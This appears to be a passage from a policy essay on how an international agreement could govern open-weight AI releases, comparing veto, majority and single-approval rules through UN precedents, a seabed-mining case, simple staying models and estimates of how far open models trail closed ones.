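The UN's founders knew that permanent members might misuse the veto, but accepted the risk to get the great powers to join. The United States had never joined the UN's predecessor, the League of Nations. Every member of the League's council could block action, so limiting the veto to five states was a step towards majority rule. At the San Francisco conference in 1945, US senator Tom Connally told the veto's critics that they could go home and report that they had torn up the Charter, and then tore up his copy. All five permanent members still belong to the UN, though they also have other reasons to stay.

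Vetoes are also less common than the famous cases suggest. With its renewal of the Western Sahara mission in October 2025, the Council had adopted 2,797 resolutions. Vetoes had blocked 264 proposals by then, about 9% of the combined total. In the 1990s, when the permanent members got on unusually well, vetoes blocked only ten drafts. The true share of blocked decisions must be higher because of pocket vetoes. Even so, most applications for open-weight releases might pass without a dispute, especially for models no more capable than existing ones.

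Russia has argued in the General Assembly that the veto should push members towards compromise, and that its use often results from tactics rather than disagreements of principle. This defence of the veto has some merit, because a member that cannot outvote the others has to address their concerns, and a holdout that demands stronger safeguards may improve a release for everyone. The defence is much weaker when the holdout's demands have nothing to do with safety.

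The record gives some reason to expect trouble between China and the United States, the two states whose consent would matter most. Although China has cast all 18 of its Security Council vetoes since 2007 together with Russia rather than alone, it already argues with the United States about chips, trade and Taiwan. A say over each other's models would give both countries more leverage in those disputes.

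### Making vetoes harder to abuse

The most obvious remedy is to list the permitted grounds for a veto, and the Court's 1948 opinion is a useful test of it. A complete list makes it harder for a member to demand an unrelated concession openly, but the member can still hide its real motive behind a listed ground. To prevent that, somebody has to judge whether the evidence supports the stated ground, as a committee does with reasoned objections to medicines. A member that objected to an AI model because it could help people make pathogens could be required to show a test result that another laboratory could repeat. No such test exists for whether a country is peace-loving, so the remedy should work better for AI models than it did for UN membership.

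Requiring written reasons for vetoes is less demanding but also less effective. Five small states proposed in 2012 that permanent members should explain their vetoes in writing. They withdrew the proposal after opposition from the permanent members and a legal opinion that it would need a two-thirds majority. Reasons can reveal that a member is using its veto as leverage, as when the Soviet Union vetoed Japan's admission while declaring its support for it. They can also embarrass the member. In 1955 the U.S. Department of State warned that any country that seemed to be blocking an overall solution would "incur the ill will" of most UN members, and the United States abstained on the Soviet-backed applicants instead of voting against them. But neither effect got Japan admitted before the Soviet Union had finished negotiating with it.

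A deadline helps only if silence counts as approval, because otherwise a holdout can simply wait. Letting each veto lapse after a fixed time, unless the objector shows evidence for an extension, would limit what a holdout could demand. Suppose again that a release is worth 60 units to the home state, and that each month of delay reduces that value by 5 units. The home state would lose all 60 units under a permanent veto but only 15 under one that lapses after three months, so an even split would give the blocker 7.5 units instead of 30. A sincere objector would have three months for further tests, but would then have to accept the release unless it had won an extension.

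Members could also let a large majority override a veto. If seven of nine can do so, a release in effect needs seven approvals, and it takes three members to stop it. One or two holdouts would have no leverage. But a lone member with good secret evidence could not stop the release, which removes one of the main reasons for having a veto.

The UN has found only partial ways round its veto. In 1949 the General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice whether it could admit new members without the Security Council's recommendation (*Competence of the General Assembly for the Admission of New Members*, 1949), and the following year the Court said it could not. The Assembly can still discuss a deadlocked matter and recommend action, and in 2016 it set up a body to collect evidence of crimes in Syria despite the Council's divisions. But it cannot impose binding duties on states as the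 Council can, and a recommendation would not help a developer that needed permission. Any way to override an AI veto would have to be in the original agreement, because veto holders would probably insist on a safeguard like the one in the UN Charter, which cannot be amended unless all five permanent members ratify the change.

Finally, the agreement could require a member to abstain when its companies compete with the applicant. Article 27(3) of the UN Charter has a similar rule, under which a party to a dispute must abstain when the Council votes on a peaceful settlement, though not when it votes on sanctions or force. Security Council Report cites eight cases of compliance between 1946 and 1951, but a scholar found 16 violations between 1952 and 1990, and compliance has been extremely rare since 1960. The Charter does not define a "dispute" or a "party" to one, and the other permanent members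 have little reason to insist on a rule that could later deprive them of their own vote. Enforcing such a rule also risks driving a member out. In 1933 the League of Nations did not count Japan's vote on a report about its occupation of Manchuria, and a month later Japan gave notice that it was leaving.

Drafters of an AI agreement could define a competitor more precisely, perhaps by the revenue a member's companies earn from similar models, and let an independent official apply the definition. But the United States and China would then have to step aside from most decisions on each other's leading models. The applicant's home state has an interest in approval, so a fair rule would exclude it as well. The remaining members would often have less experience testing advanced models than the excluded states. It might work better to let those states examine the model and submit findings but not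 vote.

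## Whether members stay, and what outsiders can release

A state that the other members have outvoted, blocked or barred from a vote may decide to leave. Even if its state stays, a developer can avoid the agreement by publishing its weights from a country that never joined. Weights released either way reach the remaining members as if there were no agreement.

### When staying is worthwhile

Suppose a member's own developers would publish good models worth W units a year to it, and other members' developers would publish bad ones that cost it D units a year. The rule blocks a fraction f of good releases and stops a fraction s of bad ones. If the other members would drop all restraint as soon as the state left, it gains from staying when sD > fW, which is the same as D/W > f/s. The five-member example, in which each member judges a release correctly 80% of the time, gives these figures:

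| Rule | Own good releases blocked (f) | Others' bad releases stopped (s) | Staying pays if D/W exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-approval recognition | 0.03% | 32.8% | 0.001 |
| Simple majority | 5.8% | 94.2% | 0.06 |
| Member veto | 67.2% | 99.97% | 0.67 |

A veto blocks about 12 times as many good releases as a simple majority does, so it gives a state with leading developers about 12 times as strong a reason to leave. In return, the state gets only slightly more protection from other members' bad releases.

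Even this is too optimistic, because restraint protects outsiders as well. If Japan left and the others went on refusing dangerous models, Japan would be as safe as before. The protection is a reason to stay only if leaving puts it at risk. Let q be the chance that the others would give up their restraint if the state left, and I the value of any benefits that only members receive. The state then stays if

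qsD + I > fW.

If W and D are equal and I is zero, a state stays under a simple majority when q is above about 6%, but under a veto only when q is above 67%. The departure of the United States or China might well end the agreement, so either could have a high q. A small state's q is probably close to zero. Drafters could raise q for the main members with a clause that releases everyone from their duties if a main member leaves, but one such departure would then end the agreement.

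Under any rule, states without AI developers have little to gain from leaving, since they have nothing to publish and would lose their vote. The exception is a state that hopes to attract developers by letting them publish freely, much as some countries register foreign ships.

Under single-approval recognition, the cautious member is unhappy because 67% of bad releases go through, but leaving would not keep the published weights out. It would also lose access to the approving state's evidence and any right to compensation. It might gain the freedom to restrict hosting at home, if the agreement had forbidden that. Membership could therefore be very stable under this rule, because members would gain little by leaving.

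### Votes that nobody can enforce

No court or police force can make a sovereign state obey a vote. In *Self-Enforcing Voting in International Organizations*, Maggi and Morelli (2006) model how international organisations choose their voting rules under this constraint. They found unanimity to be the best system under a wide range of assumptions, which helps explain why it is so common. A state that can veto joint action never has to carry out a decision it opposes, so it has no reason to break the rules.

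I think this supports letting any one member approve an open-weight release, rather than giving each member a veto.

Only a refusal needs enforcing, because it requires a developer and its home state to hold back. A member veto lets one government impose a refusal on a home state that wants the release. Under single-approval recognition, a model stays unpublished only if every member refuses it, including the home state, so no member has to obey a refusal it opposes.

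A home state may still accept a refusal if it expects enough benefit from the agreement later. Suppose membership is worth v units a year, and the state values each year's gains at a fraction δ of the previous year's. Its future membership is then worth vδ/(1 − δ), and it will accept a refusal only if the refused model is worth less than that. With v = 5 and δ = 0.9, future membership is worth 45 units, so the state would give up a model worth 30 units but not one worth 60. If it expects AI to transform the world within a few years and cares mainly about the near future, δ might be 0.7. Future membership is then worth only about 12 units, and the state would release either model despite a refusal.

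A veto produces more refusals than a majority vote, so it frustrates members more often. A government would be most frustrated by the refusal of a model it considered decisive for its economy or army, and such a model could also be among the most dangerous.

These results assume that members are fairly similar. Caro-Burnett (2020), in *Optimal Voting Rules for International Organizations*, applied a related model to the United Nations and found that when members differ, it can be best to give voting power to only some of them. For open weights, that might mean the states with leading developers, whose cooperation matters most. But the states without a vote would still bear the harm from a bad release.

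### A mining company finds another regulator

A deep-sea mining company recently sought permission outside an international agreement. The International Seabed Authority regulates mining of the ocean floor in international waters. It has about 170 member states, according to S&P Global, but the United States is not one of them. An American law lets the US government license such mining itself.

The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, explored part of the Pacific seabed under licences from the Authority, through partnerships with Nauru and Tonga. According to GEO365, these licences do not allow commercial production, and the Authority has not agreed on how companies can get one that does. Its members have been working on a mining code since 2014. Some of the delay is deliberate, since more than 40 governments support a moratorium until scientists know more about the environmental risks, according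 to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Nations Meeting in Jamaica Urged to Maintain Deep-Sea Mining Moratorium* (2026).

In April 2025 the company applied to the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) instead, asking among other things to mine 25,160 square kilometres. In January 2026, NOAA merged its reviews for exploration and mining into one (S&P Global, *US finalizes rule to fast-track deepsea mining in international waters*, 2026). By 9 November 2026 the company still had no permit but expected a decision by mid-December (Marine Technology News, *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month*, 2026).

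Nauru, which renamed itself Naoero in July 2026, stayed in the Authority when the company went outside it. It revised its commercial agreement with the company, as Scoop reports, and still sponsors a subsidiary called NORI. The Authority began to examine whether NORI was breaking its exploration contract, and NORI sued. On 18 July, the court ordered the Authority to follow due process and explain its questions, according to ITLOS's *Seabed Disputes Chamber Delivers Its Order in Case Concerning an Inquiry* (2026). The court did not suspend the inquiry, as Hong notes in *Before Exploitation Begins* (2026). Two days later, the Authority's council extended NORI's contract by five years, according to PINA's *Naoero backs fair seabed governance as ISA extends NORI exploration contract* (2026).

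The company has therefore stayed in the international system while seeking permission outside it. An AI developer could do the same by setting up a subsidiary in a non-member state and publishing its most capable model there, while continuing to submit its other models to the members. Its home state could remain a member in good standing and might even welcome the arrangement.

Moving a release to another jurisdiction would be much faster than moving a mining project. The Metals Company waited more than a year and a half for an American decision and would still need ships and buyers, which gives other governments time to respond, for example by refusing to import the metal. A developer could send a file to a subsidiary there and publish it the same day, without a buyer.

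Members would have to act before the file left. They could treat any transfer of unreleased weights to a non-member as a release that needs permission, much as China's draft export controls cover some transfers of AI technology. This would work as long as the developer's staff and servers were on a member's territory and that member's government wanted to enforce the rule. It would not stop the developer from training its next model elsewhere.

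The seabed case also suggests that an agreement loses applicants when it makes them wait. A company can improve its application after a refusal, but it has little guidance for doing so while it waits a decade for rules. Still, The Metals Company might have gone to Washington even sooner if it had been refused promptly.

### How far open models trail closed ones

Outsiders matter only if they can publish a comparable model. A rough guide is how long open-weight models take to match the best closed ones, and most recent estimates fall between three and seven months.

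*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares models on an index that combines many tests. On 3 December 2026, the leading open model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, with a score of 337. A closed model had reached that score 93 days earlier. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and it grows each day until the next strong open release. Using a different index, the research group Epoch AI found that open models have lagged closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026.

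The lag seems to be longer for cyberattacks. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at six to seven months as of October. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, put it at four to seven months in July, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. On 70 short tasks, the Chinese model GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months before it. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a closed model almost seven months older. A run cost about $46 with GLM-5.2, compared with $85 with the closed model.

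These figures could understate the lag. *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones, which are harder for developers to train for. AISI also warns that its results do not show whether open models will soon match the large jump in hacking ability that two closed models made in April 2026. The figures could also overstate the lag, because AISI made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open models.

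*Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) lists ten key open-weight releases between January 2025 and August 2026. Nine came from Chinese companies, and the other was OpenAI's gpt-oss. The last entry from a country other than China or the United States is a French model from December 2023. Amazon published a strong American model, Ergo, on 1 December 2026, but Raschka puts it about three months behind Kimi K3.1 Pro.

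Members that exclude China would have achieved almost nothing by refusing to let Amazon publish Ergo, at least on this general measure, because anyone could already download a better Chinese model. A refusal would gain time only if the model was well ahead of whatever outsiders had published.

### What a few months are worth

Suppose members block the release of a model that matches the best closed ones, and an outsider releases an equally capable model four to seven months later. If nothing else changes, the refusal postpones both the harm and the benefit. It achieves more if defenders use the time to fix the weaknesses that attackers would exploit. This is why AISI describes the gap as preparation time.

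The value of the delay depends on how quickly defenders repair weaknesses. Suppose a model gives steady benefits for 18 months, until a better one replaces it. A four-month delay then loses 22% of the benefit, and a seven-month delay loses 39%. Suppose also that the harm is proportional to the weaknesses that remain when attackers get the weights. If a weakness takes m months to repair on average, a fraction e^(−t/m) of the weaknesses remains after t months. A refusal is worthwhile when it prevents more harm than the benefit it loses.

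| Average repair time | Harm prevented (4 → 7 months' delay) | Refusal pays if harm/benefit exceeds (4 → 7 months' delay) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 74% → 90% | 0.30 → 0.43 |
| 1 year | 28% → 44% | 0.78 → 0.88 |
| 2 years | 15% → 25% | 1.45 → 1.54 |

A short delay can be right even for a model that would do more good than harm if published at once, as long as repairs are quick. If they are slow, the delay may not be worthwhile even for a model that would do somewhat more harm than good. Delay is therefore more useful against attacks on software that its makers can update quickly than against a new virus, for which defences might take years. But if the virus could kill millions, delaying it by even a few months might justify refusing the release.

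Getting a security fix to users also takes longer than writing it. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, turned published security fixes for six Firefox releases into working attacks before users had received the updates, at about $1,000 per release. Hospitals and factories that update their systems once a year would benefit little from a four-month delay.

Outsiders sometimes delay a release, but members cannot count on them to be careful. Abdullahi reports in *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* that Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 while it completed safety work. But its earlier model, GLM-5.2, refused none of the offensive hacking or risky biology tasks in a test by the non-profit SaferAI, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

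### Allies, rivals or nearly everyone

A refusal is effective only until the fastest outsider publishes an equal model, so who the members are matters more than how many there are. Suppose one outsider could match a refused model immediately, a second in six months and a third in two years. If the first joins, a refusal delays the release of an equal model by six months, but if only the third joins, there is still no delay.

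Adding members makes both single approval and vetoes more error-prone. The figures below are for the same 80% accuracy as before.

| Members | Single approval: bad releases that pass | Member veto: good releases blocked | Simple majority: mistakes of each kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 36% | 36% | Same as a veto |
| 9 | 87% | 87% | 2% |
| 21 | 99% | 99% | 0.1% |

A club of American allies would be the easiest to form. Its members already share some intelligence and testing methods, so they could plausibly accept a majority vote or trust one another's approvals, with a right to object. A veto would be harder to justify because it would block many harmless models from members' own developers, and users would turn to Chinese ones. The club could avoid pointless refusals by exempting models no more capable than those outsiders had already published. Refusing more advanced models might delay the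 release of open-weight models with similar capabilities by several months.

An agreement between the United States and China would cover every release on Lambert's list since the French one in 2023. With only two members, a majority means both, so the choice is between requiring one approval and requiring both. Requiring both would block 36% of good releases, roughly half as many as if each of five states held a veto. Each government would also know that if it left, the other would probably stop restraining releases, so q would be high. A veto therefore has the best chance of lasting with these two members, although either government could still use it to bargain over chips or Taiwan. French developers, and American or Chinese developers that moved abroad, would remain free to publish.

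A near-universal treaty would leave developers few countries outside it where they could release a model. A veto would hardly work, since at least one of a hundred or more governments would nearly always object. Single approval would be little better than no treaty, because a developer could almost always find one willing regulator. That leaves a joint body, probably with a small council that decides on individual models. But most members would have a q near zero, and any one of them could leave and offer itself as a place to publish. The Seabed Authority's unfinished mining code also suggests that so many states might take a long time to agree on standards.

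### What could hold members in

If the other members' restraint is not enough to keep a state in, the agreement needs benefits that outsiders do not get, or penalties for leaving. In the earlier example, if a state's departure would not affect anyone else's restraint and its good releases are worth 100 units a year, these benefits or penalties would need to be worth at least 67 units under a veto, but only 6 under a simple majority.

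**Access to chips** is the most obvious incentive. States that control the supply of advanced chips could sell them freely to members and restrict sales to others, as Trager and colleagues propose for uncertified countries. This would matter to a state that wants to train advanced models, but much less to one that only wants to publish a model it has already trained. Companies can also rent chips in other countries, which Lambert (2026), in *Podcast #21*, calls the remote access loophole. A chip ban would give excluded states more reason to make their own chips, and the threat of a ban would not help keep the United States as a member, because it controls much of the supply.

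**Shared access to closed models** could attract states that have no leading developers. Members might get the best closed models early, particularly to find and fix flaws in their own software. Open models currently lag behind these by about four to seven months, so members would be that far ahead of states that rely on open models. The offer is less attractive if the supplier can withdraw it, and the American government has already blocked allies from leading models. China would need the offer less because it has strong models of its own.

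**Market access** puts pressure on companies more than on states. Members could bar a developer that published without permission from selling other products to their businesses. Many developers of open models earn money by running them for customers, so the threat of losing a large market could give them reason to comply. But it would not deter a developer with no foreign sales, and a state that lost access could retaliate. Members would also hurt their own businesses by excluding the supplier of a cheap and useful model.

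**Controls on hosting**, such as orders to download sites and cloud companies to remove an unauthorised model, would work best for the largest models, but not for long, because smaller models soon catch up. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on consumer hardware matched the best AI from a year or less earlier. Governments must also be willing to use the controls, and Washington debated a ban on open models in the summer of 2026 but decided against it, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026). States could coordinate such controls without everyone's consent, as Wassenaar members did with their parallel export controls.

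A long notice period would have smaller drawbacks than any of these. If a state had to keep to the rules for a year after announcing that it was leaving, it would gain little by leaving over a single refused model, because outsiders would probably have released an equally capable one by then. A government could ignore the notice period, but it would then be openly breaking the agreement instead of using its right to leave, and the other members could prepare their response in advance.
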